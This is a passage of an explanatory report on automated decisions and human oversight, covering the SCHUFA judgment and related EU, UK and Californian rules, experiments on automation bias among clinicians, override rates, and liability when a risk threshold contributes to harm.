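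The argument from lending law is weaker than it looks, because those rules mainly prevent banks from lending to people who cannot repay. They are poor evidence about refusals, since a bank that rejects an applicant on the score alone may never check their income.

Claimants also have difficulty obtaining specific proof. A refusal letter may mention the score, but it will not show how the bank treated other applicants with similar scores. The Bayreuth presumption addresses this by shifting the burden of proof to SCHUFA. That is fairer to the claimant, but SCHUFA may not have the bank's files either. The bank has the best evidence, but it was not a party to these cases.

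### Tests of meaningful human involvement

A bank that wants its refusals to count as human decisions has to show that a person's involvement was more than a token gesture, under guidance that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The AI Act's separate duty of human oversight will not replace this test, because a system can have a capable overseer and still make individual decisions alone.

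The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar idea into legislation. Under its rules on automated decisions, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

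The consequences of failing the test are milder in the UK than in the EU. The Act generally permits automated decisions, provided the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. Bristows notes that the SCHUFA judgment does not bind UK courts, although the UK's data protection regulator has continued to refer to EU case law.

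California's privacy regulations are more specific about the human reviewer, who must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Without such a person, the business is using automated decision-making technology. For significant decisions, it must then notify people, give them access to information and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover lending decisions, but California's privacy law exempts personal information that falls under the federal financial privacy statute, so many ordinary bank loans will be outside them.

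California's test is about how the reviewer works, while the SCHUFA test is about what happens to applicants, so the two can give different results. A clerk who studies every file for ten minutes and still refuses 98% of low scorers could pass the Californian test, but the scoring company might still be making an automated decision under SCHUFA. A clerk who approves a third of low scorers on a whim, without opening their files, would fail in California even though the score did not determine the outcomes. A bank should therefore collect evidence of both how its reviewers work and what happens to applicants.

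### Three workflows at one bank

The invented bank could deal with the 2,000 applicants who score below 90% in three ways. The software could refuse them all. A clerk could confirm each refusal, with power to make exceptions. Or an underwriter, a specialist in assessing loans, could weigh the score against income, savings and bank statements.

| Applicants refused | Automatic refusal | Clerk | Underwriter |
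|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 who score below 90% | 2,000 (100%) | 1,960 (98%) | 1,300 (65%) |
| The 200 closest below the threshold | 200 (100%) | 190 (95%) | 80 (40%) |
| The 200 closest above the threshold | 30 (15%) | 30 (15%) | 60 (30%) |

The last two rows are the most informative. Applicants who score 89.9% should be much like those who score 90.1%, so a large difference in their refusal rates must come mostly from the threshold. The difference is 85 percentage points with automatic refusal, 80 with the clerk and 10 with the underwriter. The overall refusal rate is less reliable evidence of the threshold's effect, because applicants with very low scores may also have little income and many debts, and a careful reviewer might refuse nearly all of them without seeing the score.

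The automatic workflow is the simplest to classify, because nobody considers an application before the bank refuses it. Letting applicants appeal to a person afterwards does not make the refusal a human decision, because Article 22 requires human intervention as a safeguard for some automated decisions. In the EU, the bank would probably rely on contractual necessity, as the Austrian energy supplier did.

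The bank should be able to say what the clerk sees besides the score, how long each case takes, and whether an exception needs a manager's permission. The reasons for the 40 approvals are especially important. If the clerk approved those people because their bank statements showed steady income, the clerk is at least sometimes weighing evidence. But if all 40 were existing customers whom the bank's policy exempts from the threshold, the clerk is only applying another rule. In either case, 98% is close to the "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA judgment, so the scoring company probably needs a legal exception.

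The underwriter's decisions are probably human because the underwriter often departs from the score on the basis of other evidence. Those departures have to include approvals of people below the threshold. An underwriter who overrode the system in a fifth of all cases, but only to refuse applicants with good scores, would still be automatically refusing everyone below the threshold. A good overall record doesn't prove that every decision was human, since the same underwriter might refuse ten people on their scores alone on a busy afternoon. The bank therefore needs a short written reason in each file.

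| | Scoring company, EU | Bank, EU | Bank, UK | California's test, if it applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic refusal | Automated decision | Automated decision | Automated, but generally allowed with safeguards | Automated |
| Clerk | Probably an automated decision | Depends on whether the clerk weighs other evidence | The same, with heavy reliance on profiling counting against the bank | Depends on the clerk's knowledge, analysis and authority |
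| Underwriter | Probably not | Probably human | Probably human | Probably human |

A high refusal rate, like a low override rate, doesn't show whether the clerk is still checking. The bank could learn more by giving the clerk a sample of files with the scores hidden. If the clerk would have approved many of the people the bank refused, the score is determining those outcomes.

### Proposed changes in the EU and Germany

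In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in a package on data rules, separate from the law that delayed the AI Act. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have resisted that change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the change.

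The preamble to a later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions except under specific conditions. But it keeps the clarification that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would help the invented bank. If several automated methods worked equally well, the bank should use the least intrusive one.

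The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expected it to have one in February 2027. In June, MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) described a parliamentary draft that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text. Article 22 applies as it stands until the institutions agree.

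The clarification about contracts would help lenders more than scoring companies, which usually have no contract with the applicant. The article refers to a contract with "a data controller", so a scoring company could argue that the bank's contract is enough. The Austrian authority, however, looked for a contract with KSV1870 itself.

A national law could give scoring companies a firmer legal basis. Germany already has a provision on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted it was adequate because it regulates how scores are used and not how they are created. At the time of PayTechLaw's review, the German legislature was working on a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act to fill that gap. Under the SCHUFA judgment, such a law must require sound statistical methods, the correction of errors and protection against discrimination. It must also let people obtain human intervention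 and challenge the decision, so even a scoring company covered by the law would need someone who can reconsider a score.

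## What keeps the professional's final judgement real

Professionals may simply follow a score even when their organisation gives them the power to reject it. Legal tests of human involvement mostly concern the reviewer's authority and the evidence they consider. Experiments and field studies can instead measure how often professionals reject a system's output when it is wrong and accept it when it is right.

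### What the professional needs

A final judgement is real if the professional can reach a different answer from the system's for good reasons and act on it. The organisation has to make that possible.

- The professional sees the case itself and the evidence about it, including evidence that the system did not use.
- The professional knows the threshold and how often the output is wrong.
- The workload leaves enough time to look.
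- The professional has the authority to disagree.
- Nobody loses pay, standing or a free evening by disagreeing.

At the invented hospital's 10% threshold, 78 of the 350 flagged patients are ill, so nearly four in five are healthy. A doctor who doesn't know this and sees only the words "high risk" may expect most of them to be ill. The hospital can also easily check whether doctors have enough time to review the cases. At ten minutes a case, 350 cases take about 58 hours, and at two minutes they take about 12. If the rota allows only 12 hours, doctors cannot look closely at most cases, whatever the hospital's policy.

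Disagreeing also has to be about as easy as agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

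In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) on some scans that had none. The table shows both studies' results by reader experience.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Falsely marked brain scans called unremarkable, without AI | With AI |
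|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. In the aneurysm study, it completely protected the most experienced readers, although each percentage comes from only 30 readings. In the mammogram study, even very experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. But that gap includes the help from good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. An AI product that was wrong 30% of the time would also lose its users' trust fairly quickly in a real clinic.

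Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the scores cover all six cases and the planted errors did no harm on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

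Estimates of how common automation bias is depend heavily on how researchers count it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, counted every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion, although some trainees might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, counted only errors unlikely to happen without the system and found them in about 7% of cases. It found no increase in these errors under time pressure, possibly because there were too few to detect a change, but time pressure appeared to make them more severe.

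Many experiments also use people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that five of the studies reporting automation bias had recruited online workers for unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of automation bias was much weaker in studies of experts doing tasks close to their normal work, and four such studies found none. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a published rate of automation bias applies to its own doctors.

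### Flags, scores and alert rates

Showing a probability with an AI system's answer can help people resist wrong answers, but it can also make them doubt right ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved reasoning problems with help from an AI system. Some saw its answer with an explanation written by a language model, and others saw it with a probability.

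| What people saw with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Probability | 75.8% | 37.5% |

On these figures, showing the probability improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 28% of the time. With a more accurate system, it leads people to reject more right answers than wrong ones, which does more harm than good unless the errors it prevents are especially harmful. People who saw the probability were right 60.5% of the time overall. A benchmark that automated some answers and used people's own responses for the rest would have reached 69.5%, so having a person make the final decision on every problem lowered accuracy. However, these people were solving puzzles and had no extra information of the kind a professional might have about a patient or a family.

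A trial with doctors gives more encouraging results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 physicians with AI training on six cases, with errors planted in ChatGPT-5.1's advice on three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating supplied by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because they saw the number and the coloured light together, the trial cannot show whether a score works better than a flag.

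Showing professionals an uncertainty score does not guarantee that they will catch the model's mistakes. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an uncertainty score beside each prediction. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. Half of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty, so the score was misleading in those cases.

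Changing the alert threshold may affect professionals' judgements less than it affects the software's output. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026) had six radiologists read chest X-rays from 375 patients, first without the software and then with it, using the same software at two thresholds. The table covers nodules, masses and similar shadows on the lungs, which 236 of the patients did not have.

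| | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from the software alone, in 236 patients | 144 | 107 |
| Radiologists' false alarms before seeing its output, in 1,416 readings | 640 | 579 |
| Radiologists' false alarms after seeing its output | 676 | 604 |
| Increase in false alarms | 36 | 25 |
| Extra correct detections, in 834 readings of patients with shadows | 27 | 27 |

Tomiyama and colleagues conclude that the higher threshold gave radiologists better specificity, at 57.3% compared with 52.3%. But most of that difference existed before the radiologists saw any output. The lower threshold showed each of the six radiologists 37 more false alarms, or 222 in total, but added only about 11 to their own combined total. The radiologists seem to have rejected nearly all the extra flags. They may have found this easier because they had just read each X-ray on their own.

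The six radiologists were also working without the pressure of a waiting clinic. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models two ways a judge might react to more "high risk" flags. The judge could rely on the flags more because they are frequent, or could start ignoring them because there are too many for one person to respond to. Both reactions are plausible, and they have opposite effects. An organisation that changes its threshold should therefore retest how its staff respond to the flags, as well as retesting the software.

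### Overrides in real work

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed child-protection workers some risk scores that were too high or too low. Researchers could not ethically have done this on purpose. The workers decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation, and from August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the software marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

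De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory, but 57% of those the software had marked by mistake. They did better when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Those extra investigations were often justified, since more than half led to services for the family, compared with 15% for the other calls in that range.

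The 57% is less reassuring because, even after a nine-point drop, workers still followed most of the mistaken flags. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since workers investigated about 45% of all calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could listen to the call and look up the family's correct records, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. Workers who start after a tool arrives may never develop that skill.

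In another field study, professionals barely reacted to the score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores at random. The models disagreed on 73% of applicants. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

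The result does not rule out an increase of up to about 1.1 percentage points in the admission rate. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an increase of that size would mean roughly a quarter more admissions. The university also used no threshold at any stage, and officers read recommendation letters that the models had never seen. The result is good evidence that experts can treat a score as one input among many, but it is little guide to how a clerk responds when the screen shows "refuse".

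Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses graded alerts. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the clinician's notes during a visit and return a colour. Green means no concern, yellow is advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda sets the level for alerts by changing the model's instructions and examples, rather than by setting a numerical threshold. After too many red alerts appeared in testing, it made the tool more lenient about incomplete patient histories.

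*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with 49 who did not, over nearly 40,000 visits. Independent doctors rated a random sample of the visits without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In that group, 3.8% of patients said they did not feel better after eight days, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

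Penda's managers tracked the share of visits in which the last alert stayed red. At first it was 35% to 40%, both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't. Penda then fixed delays in the software, coached clinicians and told each of them how their rate ranked against their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid triggering red alerts at all, and the share of their visits with one fell from 45% to 35%.

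### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose two doctors at the invented hospital each review the same 350 flagged patients and send 70 home, so both have an override rate of 20%. One studies the files and picks 70 healthy people, while the other picks at random and sends home about 16 people who are ill.

The ideal override rate also depends on the threshold. If doctors could recognise every false alarm, they would override 67% of flags at a threshold of 20%, 78% at 10% and 83% at 5%. A hospital that lowers its threshold to catch more illness should therefore expect more overrides, and a manager who treats the increase as resistance to AI would push doctors to accept false alarms.

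*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* presents a fall in the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29% as a success. Clinicians overrode only 1.7% of predictions with a stated confidence of 90% to 99%. If those confidence scores were accurate, between 1% and 10% of these predictions were wrong, so clinicians may have caught every error or missed most of them.

A high rate of disagreement can be just as misleading. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. They kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. But they switched in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, so keeping their own answer was not in itself a sign of sound independent judgement. The AI's advice corrected 139 errors and caused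 82, while 1,245 errors it could have corrected remained.

Professionals' own confidence does not reliably show them when the AI is wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, but their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy.

It is more useful to compare how often professionals override the system when it is wrong with how often they override it when it is right. The Allegheny fault accidentally made a version of this comparison possible. A hospital can do it deliberately in training sessions by using old cases with known outcomes and changing some of the scores. A doctor who overrides 60% of the wrong scores and 5% of the right ones is adding judgement, but one who overrides 20% of both is not.

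### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that oversight rules can do harm. Governments have adopted policies that forbid decisions made by software alone, preserve officials' discretion or require meaningful human involvement.

1. These policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
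2. The condition protects the public only if people can actually spot and correct the algorithm's errors.
3. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do this reliably.
4. The policies therefore reduce scrutiny of flawed algorithms without fixing them, and they leave front-line staff to take the blame.

Police face search in Britain fits this argument closely. The Home Office responded to evidence of bias by pointing to human checks, but its tests had not covered those checks, and inspectors later found failings in them.

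The third step is the most open to dispute. The Allegheny workers did correct many wrong scores, and the admissions officers did not simply follow theirs. Lee and colleagues also cite a study of the Allegheny tool by Cheng and others, which found that the gap between the rates at which workers investigated Black and white children would have been 20% if they had followed the algorithm alone, but their judgement reduced it to 9%. However, discretion can also widen racial disparities. Lee and colleagues cite Albright's finding that judges in Kentucky overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

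Another reply comes from De-Arteaga and colleagues, who argue against full automation because removing people would also remove the only check on faults nobody predicted. This is a good reason to keep the Allegheny workers, but it does not really answer Green, who does not propose to automate everything. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works before they rely on it.

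That proposal still holds despite the replies, because the field evidence varies so much from place to place. Allegheny's workers could draw on the call, the records and years of practice without a score. An agency whose staff have none of these cannot cite Allegheny's results as evidence that its own oversight works. It would have to test its staff on cases where the algorithm is wrong. If they miss most of the errors, it should fix or drop the algorithm instead of requiring another sign-off.

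### Comparing safeguards

Most safeguards for professional judgement cost time, data or convenience, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Safeguard | How it should help | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the output | The professional has an independent view to compare with the system's | No clear gain in average accuracy | A minute or more per case |
| Showing the score with its error rates | Professionals can give weak outputs less weight | One positive trial with doctors, but mixed results elsewhere | Outcome data for each band of scores |
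| Withholding some outputs | Advice that tends to mislead never reaches the professional | Positive or neutral in two early studies | An experiment to find out which outputs mislead |
| Recording reasons for overrides | Patterns can reveal faults in the system | Little direct testing | Disagreeing becomes more work than agreeing |
| Auditing cases below the threshold | Finds errors that no reviewer had a chance to catch | Strong where errors are common | Expert time, or a long wait for outcomes |
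| Avoiding agreement targets | Professionals gain nothing by giving in | Indirect, and Penda's results partly point the other way | Managers lose a simple measure |

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether 70 American doctors did better on written cases when they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Doctors averaged 75% before they had any AI help. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then saw it scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, or about a minute and a half among doctors who followed the instructions. An extra minute and a half for each of the invented hospital's 350 patients adds up to about nine hours.

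The trial did not include planted errors, so it mainly measured how well doctors used good advice. It provides little evidence on whether answering first helps them resist bad advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tests this more directly, because some of its AI predictions were wrong. People who had to engage with a pair of faces before they could see the advice did no better overall than people who saw it at once. Those who could choose whether to see the advice were more likely to follow it when they asked for it, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

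Even so, it is useful to record the doctor's answer before they see the system's output. The record shows whether the doctor agreed with the system independently or changed their mind, which an override rate cannot show. It may also affect how a jury sees the doctor after a mistake. However, the hospital should keep the doctor's answer from the AI system, because a second opinion that copies the first is a weak check. Everett and colleagues saw signs that the AI's supposedly independent analysis leaned towards the doctor's answer when it had access to it.

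The invented hospital could show each score with its error rate. Beside a score of 12%, it could write, "Of every 100 patients here who score from 10% to 20%, about 14 are ill." This tells doctors more than "high risk" and takes a few seconds to read. The hospital would need to record its own patients' outcomes and update the figure regularly, because an old error rate could mislead doctors as an old threshold could.

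Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, work out when to withhold an AI's output. Suppose doctors misjudge 20% of one kind of case on their own and 12% when they see the AI's score. Showing the score prevents eight errors per 100 cases. If they misjudge 10% of another kind on their own but 14% with the score, the hospital should hide it for those cases. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy shows the output where it prevents the most errors, up to the limit set by the budget.

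Unlike deferral, the method leaves every decision to a person. In two user studies, it did as well as or better than letting people choose when to see the advice, but people seemed less willing to follow advice that arrived automatically than advice they had requested. The method also needs past decisions on the same cases, made both with and without the advice, and few hospitals have these.

Requiring reasons only for overrides can discourage staff from overriding the system. A doctor who can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree has an incentive to agree, especially at the end of a shift. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that even small amounts of effort matter. The hospital could ask for a one-line reason whether the doctor agrees or disagrees, or ask for reasons in a random tenth of all cases. Staff also need to know that nobody will use their reasons against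 them. The ICO's *Task 5*, guidance on preparing staff to use AI, warns that people may over-comply because they fear that disagreeing with a system will create accountability or legal problems. It also warns against the opposite bias, in which staff dismiss a useful system because they distrust AI.

At Penda, an audit of 100 visits below the threshold would find many errors. Independent doctors found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of the visits that ended with a green light for diagnosis, and treatment errors in 33.6% of those that ended with a green light for treatment. In the invented hospital, illness below the threshold is rare, so tracing patients who later fall ill works better than such an audit.

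The same data complicate the advice against agreement targets. Penda ranked clinicians by how seldom they left an alert red, and the benefits were larger during the period when it did so. The reduction in treatment errors was 12.7%, compared with 4.3% in the first month. The coaching and the faster software may explain part of the improvement, but pressure to respond to alerts does not seem to have done obvious harm overall.

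However, the independent doctors judged that 54% of the diagnoses clinicians left red were not errors. For laboratory tests and other investigations, visits left red had no more errors than visits left green. The independent doctors often disagreed with one another, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a clinician with a rate of zero has probably given up some sound decisions. By the end of the study, a tenth of the clinicians had reached zero. Penda could keep the benefit and reduce this risk by reviewing a sample of red alerts and ranking clinicians on whether their final decision was right, whether or not they followed the alert.

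### Professional rules that reserve the decision

Some laws and professional rules reserve certain decisions for a qualified person, whatever the software's score. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make those decisions, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

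The law covers the first condition for real judgement well, because it specifies what evidence the reviewer must consider. It does not set a minimum review time or limit how many cases one physician can review in a day. It also restricts only decisions against the patient. An insurer could let software approve every request above a threshold and send the rest to a physician, who would mainly see requests the software had marked as doubtful. After a long run of justified refusals, the physician may find it harder to notice a request that deserves approval.

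The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, says that lawyers who use generative AI may not hand over their professional judgement to it, and that how much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate may not need to read every contract in a large set. The opinion also makes it easier to spend time on review, because a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for reviewing the tool's draft, though not for hours the tool saved. It is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules.

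Britain's General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI, as with any other technology. In its 2024 guidance, the US Federation of State Medical Boards expects doctors to be able to give reasons for following an AI recommendation as well as for departing from it. This is sensible because it does not make agreeing with the AI the easier choice. But these statements bind doctors, not the hospitals that employ them. A doctor with two minutes per case has the same professional duty as one with ten, and usually has no power to change the rota. Regulators can also allow AI to make decisions previously reserved for professionals, as Utah did when it let an AI agent renew prescriptions.

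England's Solicitors Regulation Authority had more control over the working arrangements when it authorised Garfield AI in 2025, because it could examine the whole firm before it opened. Garfield uses a language model to help businesses recover small unpaid debts through the courts. The regulator wanted assurance that the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system is not allowed to propose case law, an area where language models tend to invent references, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

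These conditions identify who answers for an error and rule out one common kind of mistake. But the client who approves each step is usually not a lawyer and may not recognise a bad letter, so the solicitors' own checks matter more. Having a solicitor read every document would be expensive for a firm that handles thousands of small claims. If the firm checked a random 100 instead, there would be a 37% chance that none of them contained a fault that affects one document in 100.

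## Who is liable when a threshold contributes to harm

Liability depends largely on what each party controlled and knew, so it varies with where a case went wrong. Suppose the invented hospital uses its three confidence bands and closes cases below 5% without anyone reading them. It can expect to miss about 13 of its 100 ill patients. Eight of them have cases that nobody reads, and readers wrongly clear about five more. The hospital will also flag 458 healthy people, and treatment may injure some of them.

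### Four kinds of claim

An injured patient in England could consider four kinds of claim.

- Professional negligence: the doctor took less care than a reasonable doctor would have.
- The hospital's own negligence: its arrangements were careless, for example because it never tested the threshold.
- Vicarious liability: the hospital pays for an employee's negligence, even if its own arrangements were sound.
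- Product liability: the manufacturer pays for an injury that a defective product caused, whether or not it was careless.

In a negligence claim, the patient must show that carelessness probably caused the injury. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains how English courts judge a doctor's care. Under a 1957 case, *Bolam*, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. A 1997 case, *Bolitho*, requires that opinion to have a logical basis, which includes weighing risks against benefits. Courts consider how likely and how serious the harm was, how burdensome a precaution would have been, and how useful the activity is. The threshold formula uses much the same considerations, but courts do not need exact numbers.

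| | Ill patient below 5%, case never read | Ill patient flagged, then wrongly cleared | Healthy patient injured by treatment after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Controlled the scores; knew its test results | Supplied a tool that flagged the patient correctly | Controlled the scores; knew how often flags were false in tests |
| Hospital | Chose the limit and left cases below it unread; could expect eight such misses | Controlled the readers' time, training and information | Chose the threshold; could expect 458 false alarms |
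| Doctor | Never saw the case | Saw the evidence and made the decision | Saw the evidence, recommended treatment and obtained consent |
| Most natural claim | The hospital's own negligence | Professional negligence, with the hospital vicariously liable | Professional negligence, including failure to explain the risks |

### An ill patient whose case nobody read

The hospital is the natural defendant here, because it chose the 5% limit and the rule that nobody reads cases below it. The eight misses do not prove negligence by themselves. The hospital could argue that reading every case below the limit would take about 1,300 readings for each extra ill patient found.

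That average is a better defence against some patients' claims than others. A patient who scored 0.1% would struggle to show that the hospital should have read their case. One who scored 4.9% had about a one-in-20 chance of being ill, and could rely on *Marriott v West Midlands*, cited by Berz, in which a small chance of serious harm made a failure to refer a patient logically indefensible. However, *Marriott* concerned a decision about one person, not a limit for thousands.

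The patient must also prove that a reading would probably have found the illness. Readers may do worse than usual on cases that the software also tends to miss. In the mammogram simulation by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists had caught about 83% of cancers overall but only 30 of the 49 (61%) that scored below the 0.05 cut-off. That is more than half, so a patient in that group might succeed on this point. If readers usually caught only 40% of such cancers, the claim would probably fail even if the hospital had been careless. The patient would also have to show that earlier treatment would have helped.

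A change record showing how the hospital weighed missed cases against extra readings would help its defence. Managers might be reluctant to record that they expected eight missed patients, in case a claimant used the figure against them. But Berz argues that courts can draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve or disclose information within its control. A hospital that deleted its scores after six months, the minimum retention period under the AI Act, could therefore struggle to defend a claim brought three years later.

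Vicarious liability is harder to apply. Berz points out that an AI system is a tool and not an employee, so the hospital is not vicariously liable for the software's mistakes as it would be for a doctor's. But the medical director who approved the threshold may be an employee, and the hospital could be liable if the director approved it carelessly.

The supplier has a reasonable defence if its scores were well calibrated and it described their limits honestly. If it then releases an update that halves every score and the hospital keeps its 5% limit, nobody would read the cases of another 14 ill patients. Those patients would have a much stronger argument that the product was defective, and the hospital might share liability if it had ignored the fall in alerts.

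### A flagged patient whom the doctor cleared

If the tool flagged the patient correctly and the doctor saw the evidence, the claim naturally focuses on the doctor's decision. A wrong decision is not necessarily negligent. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* distinguishes understandable misses from negligent ones, but warns that hindsight makes the distinction hard to apply. Once somebody has pointed out an abnormality on a scan, it can look obvious even to an untrained juror.

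Berz argues that ignoring an AI system is not automatically negligent, even if it outperforms the average doctor. On this view, a duty to use or follow the system arises only if an institution has also validated it and doctors have enough information to interpret it. This is a sensible approach to thresholds, because how strongly a flag suggests illness depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, a third of the invented hospital's flagged patients are ill, compared with 17% at a threshold of 5%.

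If the doctor was negligent, the hospital would usually pay through vicarious liability. The hospital could also be negligent itself if its rota allowed two minutes for a case that needed ten, or if it never told doctors how often the flags were wrong. A patient can bring both claims, and a court could find both the doctor and the hospital at fault.

### A healthy patient injured by treatment

At a threshold of 5%, 83% of the patients the tool flags are healthy, so a false alarm does not by itself show that anyone was careless. The doctor's treatment decision matters more. Among patients who score from 10% to under 20%, only 14% are ill, and operating on one of them without a confirming test would be hard to defend.

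A patient may also be able to claim that they did not give informed consent. According to Berz, English law requires doctors to explain the risks that a reasonable person would consider significant, as well as any uncertainty about the diagnosis. A doctor who says only that "the AI found a high risk" may leave out the most important fact, that about 86 of every 100 patients with similar scores are healthy. If the patient would have refused surgery after hearing this, failing to explain it could be negligent.

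Most of the other healthy patients would have little to claim for, because an unnecessary scan and an anxious week seldom amount to a serious injury. The family of someone who dies of a missed cancer would have a much larger claim. A hospital that chose its threshold to minimise compensation would therefore tend to set it too low, because it would take into account the harm from missed cases but little of the harm from false alarms.

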